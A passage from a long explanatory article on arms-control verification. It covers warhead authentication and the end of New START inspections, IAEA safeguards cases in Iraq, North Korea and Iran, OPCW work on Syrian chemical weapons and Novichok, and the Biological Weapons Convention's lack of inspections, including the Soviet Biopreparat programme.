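For example, a detector that should receive 600 neutrons starts with a count of 400 and ends at about 1,000. Every other detector also ends at about 1,000, so the inspector sees a uniform image with no trace of the design. A different object lets through different numbers of neutrons and leaves a visible pattern.

A host presenting a fake warhead could load the detectors to match it. To detect this, the inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors goes behind the accepted warhead and which goes behind the object under test. A set loaded to match the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the accepted warhead, where it would produce a pattern that reveals the cheating. After five rounds, the host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

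In 2016 Princeton researchers showed, using metal blocks that held no secrets, that such detectors could tell different arrangements apart without revealing them. The method still needs one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine. Inspectors might get one from a missile chosen at random on an active base, since a state is unlikely to arm its own missiles with fakes.

### How the inspections ended

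The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia formally barred American inspectors. Ritter (2022), a former inspector at Votkinsk who was critical of American policy, reported Russia's explanation that the United States was demanding access to Russian sites while denying Russian inspectors access to its own. In February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, but it stopped supplying the data needed to check its compliance.

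New START expired on 5 February 2026, after almost six years without an inspection. Putin had offered to observe its main limits for one more year. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discusses a press report of an informal deal in Abu Dhabi to stay within the limits for six months while talks began. Counted from the expiry, those six months would have ended in August. Neither the offer nor the reported deal included verification or agreed definitions.

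Lewis thought American submarines returning to port might go back to sea with more warheads on their missiles, without Russia knowing. The United States had also disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each submarine to meet the treaty's limits, a change he believed it could easily reverse. A satellite might detect work on the tubes, but not the extra warheads.

President Trump called New START badly negotiated and said he wanted a new treaty. Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control* that a treaty between two countries is no longer adequate, because China is forecast to have 1,500 warheads by 2035. Under a trilateral treaty, China would have to accept foreign inspectors at its missile bases, which it has never done.

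## Finding undeclared nuclear plants and material

Foreign inspectors are much more common at civilian nuclear plants than at missile bases. More than 180 states without nuclear weapons let them in and, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, whose inspectors check that none of it has gone into weapons. In 1991 the IAEA learned that Iraq, which it had inspected for years, had secretly built an enrichment industry.

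### Keeping accounts of declared material

Inspectors work much like auditors in a warehouse. At a reactor they count fuel bundles and test some of them for dummies. Enrichment and reprocessing plants handle uranium and plutonium as gas, liquid or powder, so inspectors there weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory. About once a year the operator measures everything in the plant. If B is the stock at the start of the year, R the receipts, S the shipments and E the stock at the end, the material unaccounted for is

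$$\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E$$

The accounts at real plants rarely balance to exactly zero, because every measurement has an error. A large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA expects an error of about 1 per cent at such plants, or 80 kg. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a theft, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the theft has to be about 3.3 times the error, or roughly 260 kg. One significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, so the accounts alone could not reliably reveal the loss of 30 bombs' worth. Closing the books every month would lower the figure for a sudden theft to about 22 kg, but a thief could still take a little at a time.

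Seals and cameras make up for much of this. Once inspectors have measured a container's contents, they close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. The traditional seal is a metal cap with a unique pattern of scratches inside, which staff record before use and check when the seal comes back to Vienna. Cameras watch doors, cranes and storage pools. If the seal is intact and the camera recorded no movement, inspectors don't need to measure the material again. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge.

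None of these methods can find a plant that a state has not declared. If a state mines its own uranium and enriches it in a secret factory, B, R, S and E at its declared plants do not change, and MUF stays near zero however carefully inspectors measure. Mayhew and colleagues quote a 1946 American report warning that inspections added to otherwise uncontrolled national programmes "will not be an adequate safeguard". The safeguards agreements of the 1970s obliged states to declare all their material, but inspectors on routine visits could go only to agreed points inside declared plants. The IAEA could in principle request a special inspection elsewhere, but before 1991 it had never done so at an undeclared site.

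### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, about twice a year and found all of it there. In other buildings at the centre, Iraqi scientists were developing electromagnetic separation, which separates uranium isotopes by bending a beam of charged uranium atoms with a magnet. Uranium-235 atoms are slightly lighter than uranium-238 atoms, so they curve more tightly and land in a separate collector.

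The United States had used such machines for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient. Few Western analysts expected anyone to revive them. Much of the design was public, and Iraq could make many of the parts without the imports that other governments watched. It built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second one at Ash Sharqat.

The programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country, and only this access let inspectors follow up the first clues. Those clues came from an Iraqi engineer who had defected and described the programme to American officials, and from American satellites that tracked equipment as Iraq moved it between sites. On 28 June inspectors arrived at a base near Fallujah just as loaded trucks were leaving. They photographed the separation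 equipment while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads, and Iraq admitted to the programme nine days later.

Iraq had by then made only about a kilogram of low-enriched uranium by this method. Another plan was probably more urgent. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq set out to make a single bomb from the highly enriched reactor fuel that inspectors were counting at Tuwaitha. The next inspection would have revealed that the fuel was missing, but perhaps not before Iraq had processed the uranium. Outsiders learned the details of the plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

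### From counting to searching

The IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to report much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to see other places when the state's declaration appears inconsistent. More than 140 states have a protocol in force, but no state has to accept one.

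Analysts in Vienna also now evaluate each state as a whole instead of judging each plant separately. They compare the state's declarations with its imports, its scientists' publications, satellite images and information from other governments. For example, a country that mines 100 tonnes of uranium a year and accounts for 60 has to explain the other 40.

The most important new instrument was a cotton cloth for collecting dust. Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed microscopic dust, which settles on walls, tools and ventilation ducts. Since 1996 inspectors have routinely wiped these surfaces with squares of cloth about 10 cm wide. They seal each cloth in two bags and label it with a code so that the laboratory does not know which country it came from.

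The laboratory first screens the cloth for radioactivity, then transfers its dust to a small disc. One common method scans the disc with a beam of ions, which knocks atoms off each particle. A mass spectrometer sorts these atoms by weight and measures what share of the particle's uranium is uranium-235. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, but it contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, which is enough to measure.

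Measuring particles one by one can reveal enriched uranium that an average would hide. Suppose a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium, which is 0.72 per cent uranium-235, and one equally large particle of 90 per cent uranium-235. Dissolving the whole cloth and measuring the result gives an average of 0.81 per cent, which would not look alarming. Measuring the odd particle separately shows that somebody has made weapons-grade uranium.

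But the particle does not show how much they made, or where. It may have arrived on second-hand equipment or somebody's shoes.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea is the clearest case in which instruments supplied the first clue to a false declaration. In May 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took swipes and samples of plutonium and waste at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site. Laboratories could date the plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which restarts the clock. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 is about

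$$2^{t/14.3} - 1$$

This is 5 per cent after one year and 10 per cent after two. The samples from Yongbyon pointed to separations in at least three different years. The plutonium traces in the waste also did not match the plutonium North Korea had presented.

The results showed that the declaration was wrong but not by how much. The missing plutonium could have been grams or several kilograms. The best evidence was probably at two suspected waste sites that American satellites had photographed. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of the sites. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

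### Iran's undeclared sites

In Iran, as with Syria's reactor, the first clues came mostly from people and intelligence services. In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile opposition group, publicly named the enrichment site at Natanz, which it may have learned about from an intelligence service. Inspectors first saw the unfinished plant in February 2003.

Swipes then disproved part of Iran's account. Iran maintained that it had not enriched any uranium. It delayed sampling at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, and refurbished the building, but inspectors still found enriched uranium particles there in August 2003. Two months later, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at the workshop. It blamed the highly enriched particles on second-hand parts from abroad, and samples from Pakistani centrifuge parts later largely supported this explanation.

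Western intelligence discovered the enrichment plant at Fordow, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). Iran reported the plant to the IAEA in September 2009, days before the American, British and French leaders announced it publicly.

The IAEA's latest investigation also began with intelligence. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of Iranian nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel shared it with the IAEA. Inspectors then looked for physical traces of the work described in the documents. Albright and colleagues give the dates of Iran's clean-up at the four sites under investigation.

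| Place | What Iran used it for | Clean-up | Inspectors' visit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | Weapons research | Late 2003 to early 2004 | June 2004 | Nothing left to sample |
| Varamin | Pilot plant for converting uranium | 2004 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Turquzabad | Storage | 2018 to 2019 | 2019 | Man-made uranium particles |
| Marivan | Tests of explosives | 2019 to 2021 | 2020 | Man-made uranium particles |

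At Varamin, the particles were still there 16 years after the clean-up. At Lavisan-Shian, Iran had removed the rubble within months and would not let inspectors examine it. A state can therefore defeat swipe sampling, but it may have to demolish the site, and satellites can detect that. Inspectors went to Lavisan-Shian because Albright's institute had published satellite images of the demolition.

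The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) reported that the IAEA had concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran replied that sabotage had contaminated the sites where inspectors found particles. Sabotage does not explain why Iran razed part of Marivan after the IAEA asked to see it. Iran had also obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

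Rauf (2025) notes in *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* that in May 2025 the IAEA had no credible sign of a current, undeclared weapons programme in Iran. The agency still could not account for the uranium and equipment from the earlier programme.

### Iran since the strikes of June 2025

Iran had already withdrawn some access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which it had never ratified. Inspectors could no longer visit undeclared places or the workshops that made centrifuges. Iran also stopped reporting new plants at the planning stage. But the IAEA was still carrying out hundreds of inspections a year at declared plants.

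On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran signed an agreement on restoring inspections in Cairo in September but cancelled it on 20 November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

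The table gives the stock of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, as of 13 June 2025. The weights come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), and the last column shows each weight multiplied by the material's highest possible enrichment.

| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235 in it, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
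| Up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |

The uranium enriched to 60 per cent is the most worrying. It holds about ten significant quantities, each containing 25 kg of uranium-235. By the standard formula for enrichment effort, enriching natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of this stock before the strikes. The IAEA normally aims to check such material every month, but by late 2026 it had not done so for almost a year and a half.

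The stock would also be easy to move. Rauf calculates that it fits in as few as 16 cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. Iran stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles regularly coming and going at the entrance, but not what they carried. The IAEA also does not know how many centrifuges Iran now has, so it does not know how quickly Iran could enrich the uranium further.

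In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had visited only one site in the previous quarter, the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA's board had reported Iran to the Security Council in September, by 23 votes to 3, but Russia and China can veto any action by the Council.

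Iran argues that the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets, as The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* reported. The fear is understandable, since an honest declaration would have to include the uranium's location. But withholding that location would also protect a weapons programme. On 29 November, Press TV's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) reported that the head of Iran's nuclear agency had ruled out inspections of facilities under threat or attack while the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes.

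Even with renewed access, inspectors could not immediately account for all the uranium. They have good records of the cylinders from just before the strikes, but they would have to search contaminated rubble that may contain unexploded bombs. Some of the uranium may have escaped as gas or dust. Less than a tenth of the 60 per cent stock, 42 kg, contains one significant quantity. If that much were missing, inspectors might be unable to tell whether the bombing had scattered it or Iran had hidden it.

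## Checking that chemical weapons are destroyed and not used

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, had a simpler task with declared weapons than nuclear inspectors, who have to track material that states may lawfully keep. States had to destroy all their declared chemical weapons, and once inspectors had watched a shell being destroyed, nobody had to seal, film or count it again. The OPCW also investigates hidden stocks and alleged attacks, and in that work it has depended much more on what governments would allow.

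### From declaration to destruction

*Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how inspectors verify that declared weapons are destroyed. A country first declares where its weapons are, how many it has and what they contain. Inspectors visit each storage site, check its contents against the declaration and secure them. They check each shipment again when it reaches the destruction plant, then monitor the plant in person or with equipment for as long as it runs. They also confirm that the weapons contain the declared agent, since a country could otherwise destroy harmless dummies and keep the real weapons. Before certifying that a stockpile has been destroyed, they check that the declarations, inventories and destruction records agree.

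On 7 July 2023 the United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapon at Blue Grass, Kentucky, and the OPCW (2023) confirmed that no declared stockpile remained. Eight states had declared 72,304 tonnes of agents. According to NACWC, the Indian office that implements the treaty, 70,493 tonnes of this were in the most dangerous category. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the American share at nearly 30,000 tonnes and the Russian share at about 40,000, so these two states had owned well over 90% of the declared total.

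Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty. The OPCW also considers destruction unfinished. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) cites the weapons that Japan abandoned in China, which the two countries are still digging up.

| Task | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stockpiles | 72,304 tonnes, all destroyed by July 2023 | NACWC |
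| Former weapons plants | 97 in 14 states: 74 destroyed, 23 converted to peaceful use | NACWC |
| Japanese weapons in China | 149,378 of 174,417 declared items destroyed by January 2026 | OPCW |
| Inspections of all kinds | More than 7,000 by 2019 | Trapp |
| Industry inspections in 2025 | 200, in 39 countries | OPCW |

The destruction took much longer than planned. The treaty set a deadline of April 2007 and allowed no extension beyond April 2012, but the United States, Russia and Libya all needed more time. In 2011 the members agreed on extra reporting, new target dates and regular visits instead of punishing the three. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, considers this a good example of how to handle a violation. It was also a fairly easy case, because destroying the agents safely had turned out to be harder and more expensive than expected, and inspectors could see how much remained.

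### Inspecting the chemical industry

Destroying old stocks doesn't stop a state from making new ones, so the OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants. The treaty sorts the most relevant chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no peaceful use, while Schedule 3 contains some that industry makes in large quantities. Plants that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts have to declare them, and many plants that make unlisted organic chemicals have to file declarations too. Inspectors check the declared figures and look for signs of weapons production.

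Trapp explains that chemistry is too varied for the OPCW to keep strict accounts of these chemicals, as the IAEA does for uranium, so inspectors rely on spot checks and estimates of risk. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2025, 130 went to plants making unlisted chemicals. The OPCW completed its 3,000th industry inspection in August 2015 and reported that the sites it visited that day were all complying (OPCW, 2015). A long run of such results is reassuring about declared plants but, as with nuclear safeguards, cannot rule out undeclared ones.

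### The inspection that nobody has demanded

To deal with undeclared plants and stocks, the treaty lets any member demand a challenge inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes how one would work. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The inspection can therefore go ahead if 11 members don't vote against it. The test-ban treaty, by contrast, requires its council's approval before an inspection can begin.

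The inspected state can delay access for up to 120 hours after it receives notice, and it can restrict what inspectors see to protect unrelated secrets. The inspection then lasts up to 84 consecutive hours. British officials who rehearsed the procedure at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access. But several countries rehearsed with teams of about ten people, while the 700-acre chemical complex imagined in Tucker's workshop would need 30.

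No state has demanded a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of violating it at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser asked for inspectors. Tucker mentions political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources and the fear that the other side would demand an inspection in return as reasons for not asking. An inspection could also easily be inconclusive. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled weapons and more likely to find a pattern of discrepancies, which a guilty state could dispute.

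In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up the disarmament expert Paul Walker's question of why Washington hadn't sent inspectors to the sites if it knew enough about them to bomb them. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states don't demand such inspections when a great power protects the violator, so they want any AI treaty to trigger inspections automatically.

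Russia protected Syria but could not have stopped an inspection alone. When Syria joined the treaty in 2013, the Executive Council gave members a stronger right. Inspectors were to visit any site that a member named, unless the OPCW's head thought the visit unwarranted or the members settled the matter among themselves, and the Council could not intervene. Nobody used that right either, so the voting rules can hardly have been the main obstacle. A more likely obstacle is that Syria could have obstructed the inspectors and Russia could have vetoed any punishment in the UN Security Council. Trapp adds that members feared a failed inspection would discredit the procedure.

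### From a soil sample to a finding

Investigators of an alleged attack interview witnesses, photograph the site and study documents, but their strongest evidence usually comes from samples, such as soil or metal fragments from the site or blood from victims. They seal and number each sample and keep a record of everyone who handles it, called the chain of custody. The OPCW's laboratory then gives the samples new codes and adds control samples whose contents it knows. It sends portions to at least two outside laboratories, which analyze them independently of each other.

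These designated laboratories must pass regular tests in which they identify chemicals in samples the OPCW has prepared. They typically separate a mixture into its components, measure the masses of the molecules and their fragments, and compare the results with reference data. They can also detect the chemicals that remain after an agent breaks down, so a sample may still be useful long after an attack.

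Testing each sample at two laboratories reduces random errors. Suppose each laboratory wrongly reports an agent in one out of 100 clean samples. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly report an agent in only one out of 10,000. But if somebody contaminated the soil before investigators divided it, both laboratories will correctly report an agent that nobody used there, and adding more laboratories would not help. Investigators can guard against this by collecting the sample themselves, which requires access to the site.

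The laboratory work has improved steadily. By 2019 the OPCW had one network of laboratories for environmental samples and another for biomedical samples, and had begun to organise a third for toxins. It has since turned its own laboratory into a larger research and training centre. A group of its advisers finished a study of chemical forensics at the end of 2025. Forensic methods may help link a sample to its source, but only if analysts have material from that source for comparison, and the suspected state often controls that material.

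### Syria before the fall of its government

In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened to attack Syria, which joined the treaty the next month under a US-Russian deal. Syria declared 1,300 tons of chemicals at 26 locations, according to SOFX, a military news site. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations eliminated the declared stock in about a year, during the civil war. Inspectors used satellite images and sealed video cameras that recorded their position to check sites they could not safely visit.

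The OPCW soon doubted that Syria had declared everything. From 2014 a special team compared the declaration with other evidence and listed 26 unresolved issues, some involving large quantities of agents and munitions. Only seven had been settled by March 2026. The inspectors knew for years that the declaration was wrong, but they could not find what was missing. The IAEA had similarly known in 1992 that North Korea's declaration was wrong.

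New reports of chemical attacks also began in 2014. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not who had used them. The mission and the declaration team both worked by agreement with the Syrian government instead of under the treaty's procedures. Trapp regards this as a practical solution, but because the OPCW's members had never negotiated rules for these teams, Syria and Russia could attack the teams' methods and standards of proof whenever they disliked the results.

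In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to identify the attackers. That body attributed several attacks to Syrian forces, and Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify those responsible in Syria. Some states that objected said this amounted to amending the treaty.

The new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council approved a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions (Arms Control Law, *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*). The members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021. This was a mild penalty for using nerve agents, and it did not get Syria to make an honest declaration.

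The team had no access to Syria until February 2025, but it published findings during that time. With the new government's help, it completed its fifth report in January 2026, more than nine years after the attack it investigated. The team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped at least one gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people.

### What inspectors found after December 2024

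Syria's government fell on 8 December 2024, and its successor promised to cooperate. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) reports that documents, interviews and visits confirmed that the old government had deliberately left important parts of its programme out of its declaration. More than 100 places may have been involved. By June 2026, Syria had helped with 32 visits by inspectors and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*.

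Evidence could be lost even when the host government was willing to cooperate. In August 2025, experts from Syria's old programme told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo, and inspectors advised the government to guard them where they were. Fighting and poor security delayed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, by which time the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that they had been removed on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors saw parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, but they can no longer establish with certainty what all 75 contained.

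The largest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites (Associated Press, 2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the rockets were of the type fired at Ghouta. This considerably strengthens the earlier findings against the old government, because investigators had reached them without seeing its stockpiles. Russia still told the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly.

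The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August 2026, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In early November, the Syrian state news agency reported that OPCW inspectors had identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

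Syria had already recovered its voting rights by then. The 2021 decision had made their return depend on specific steps, and the OPCW said in November 2025 that Syria had not completed them. In July 2026 the Executive Council restored the rights anyway, adopting a proposal with 66 sponsors, according to Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (2026). Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) gives the reason as a "significant change in circumstances". Restoring the rights was probably sensible, because the new government was opening sites that its predecessor had hidden. But the members were rewarding cooperation while the inventory was still far from complete.

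*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, doubts his country can produce a fully accurate declaration of its chemical weapons. He partly blames Israeli air strikes and the wider regional conflict. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after the old government fell, to keep the weapons from extremists. The OPCW also had to evacuate its team in March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

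### Novichok and the treaty's lists

Russia destroyed its declared stock under the same inspections as other countries. But Soviet chemists had developed a group of nerve agents, now called Novichok, that the treaty's lists did not include. In March 2018 somebody used one in the English city of Salisbury to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. Britain asked the OPCW to check its identification of the agent, and the OPCW's designated laboratories confirmed it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility.

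Holding Novichok as a weapon was already illegal, because the treaty defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. It covers any toxic chemical made or kept to harm people, including those not yet invented. The lists have the narrower function of determining which chemicals trigger industry declarations and routine inspections, and Novichok agents triggered neither. Governments may have had a reason not to raise the subject, since would-be poisoners can also learn from a public list which chemicals matter.

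The members added two groups of these agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, the first time they had extended the lists. The new entries did not cover a related agent used in 2020 to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who survived. At the organisation's annual conference in 2021, 55 states issued a joint statement about the case, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, but none of them demanded a challenge inspection.

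Trapp points out that Britain hinted at an undeclared part of the Russian programme but never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW. Britain treated the Salisbury attack mainly as a criminal case. That made sense for finding the individual attackers, but a criminal investigation in England could not establish what Russian laboratories held.

In February 2026 five European governments said that Alexei Navalny, who had died in prison two years earlier, had been killed with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a frog. Epibatidine is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of controlled chemicals, but the OPCW's head said that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention may also apply, but it has no inspectors.

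### Tear gas in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has raised a different difficulty because CS, the tear gas in question, also has a legal use. The treaty allows police to use it to control crowds but forbids its use as a method of warfare. States have to declare which riot-control agents they hold but don't have to accept routine inspections of their stocks, so the OPCW cannot check that a government is keeping its CS for the police.

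At Ukraine's request, the OPCW made three technical visits and reported on them in November 2024, February 2025 and June 2025. Ukrainian investigators had collected soil and grenades along the front line. For each visit, two designated laboratories separately found CS in samples, and the OPCW confirmed that the chain of custody was intact. The identification of CS is about as firm as the method allows, but OPCW staff did not collect the samples, so their conclusion about where the CS came from depends partly on Ukrainian records.

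The visits were meant to identify chemicals, not who had used them. Each side accuses the other, and finding CS in a trench does not show who fired the grenade. The 2018 decision lets the OPCW identify attackers only in Syria. It would need a new decision from its members to do the same in Ukraine, though it can already lend experts to Ukraine's own investigation.

Russia asked for a technical visit of its own in July 2025, and the two sides were still discussing the legal and technical terms in March 2026. There are also allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan, but the OPCW has no authority to investigate there on its own initiative, and by March 2026 no government had sent it a sufficiently substantiated request.

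## Finding a hidden biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, as the chemical treaty does, but it has no inspectors. Inspectors would have the hardest job in arms control. A missile needs a launcher, and a nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium from a large plant, but a biological programme can use the same equipment as a vaccine factory, in a building that looks like one.

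The quantities are also much smaller. Microbes multiply, so a state can destroy its stock before a visit and grow another from a small sample afterwards. For the same reason, inspectors cannot track the amount of material as they do with plutonium.

Satellites and remote sensors can detect few signs of a hidden biological weapons programme. Images may show fences, ventilation equipment and guarded storage, but laboratories that lawfully study dangerous diseases need these too. Unless something escapes by accident, the programme also sends no signal across borders comparable to the seismic waves from a nuclear test.

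Even inside the building, inspectors would have to establish what the work is for. The convention forbids biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, so a state may lawfully keep a deadly organism to develop a vaccine against it. The Indian research institute IDSA (2023) points out that the convention lacks the lists and threshold quantities that give inspectors something to check under the chemical treaty.

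### A treaty without inspectors

Britain, which had already given up its biological weapons programme, proposed a treaty in July 1969 to ban biological weapons separately from chemical ones. President Nixon ended the American programme that November. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, the British draft provided for verification and banned research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions from the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. Cross (2021) explains that American officials thought Moscow was unlikely to accept inspections on its territory. The American negotiator called the convention a "gentleman's agreement". A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

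The United States also undermined confidence in its own disarmament. Until mid-1971 American agencies fed Soviet intelligence false information, which after Nixon's announcement included the claim that a secret American programme continued. Meanwhile, the United States invited Soviet officials to see its converted laboratories, but they showed no interest. CISSM found no mention of the deception in the available Politburo records, so it may not have influenced Soviet policy.

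When the Soviet Union ratified the convention in 1975, it said it had no biological weapons, but it was expanding a programme that dated from the 1920s.

### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders decided to expand the programme sometime between 1969 and 1971, according to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West, and leading scientists used the military's interest to win money for modern genetics. Soon after signing the convention in 1972, the government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to carry out much of the new work.

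*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the programme. The non-military sites worked under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences, and the ministries of health and agriculture. An outside observer could easily have known that most of these places existed, but what some of their staff did was secret.

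CISSM describes three explanations of what Biopreparat's institutes did, each given to a different group. The public and most outsiders were told that an institute did civilian work, and about 15 per cent of the work was civilian. Staff with some clearance were told that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only a small group officially knew that it was developing weapons. At Vector, a large institute in Siberia, this group numbered 30 out of 4,200 employees.

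An inspector who interviewed ten Vector employees at random would have had about a 7 per cent chance of meeting one of the 30. With 100 interviews the chance would have been about even, but that person could still have lied. The secrecy was probably less complete than the clearances suggest, since one of the programme's leading scientists later said that anybody could have guessed the purpose of the work. But a guess is much weaker evidence than the documents, which the KGB controlled.

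The secrecy also applied within the government. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the leadership made its decisions or how the military planned to use the weapons. The defectors the West later relied on could therefore describe laboratories in detail but not Soviet strategy.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city 1,400 km east of Moscow that is now called Yekaterinburg. Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. Soviet officials said that people had eaten or handled meat from infected animals, while American agencies suspected that the bacteria had escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city.

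The official explanation was believable because anthrax had long been present among livestock in the region. The authorities had also acted as if meat were the cause, putting up posters that warned against uninspected meat and burning meat they confiscated at checkpoints on roads into the city. In 1988 Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak presented their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues thought the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

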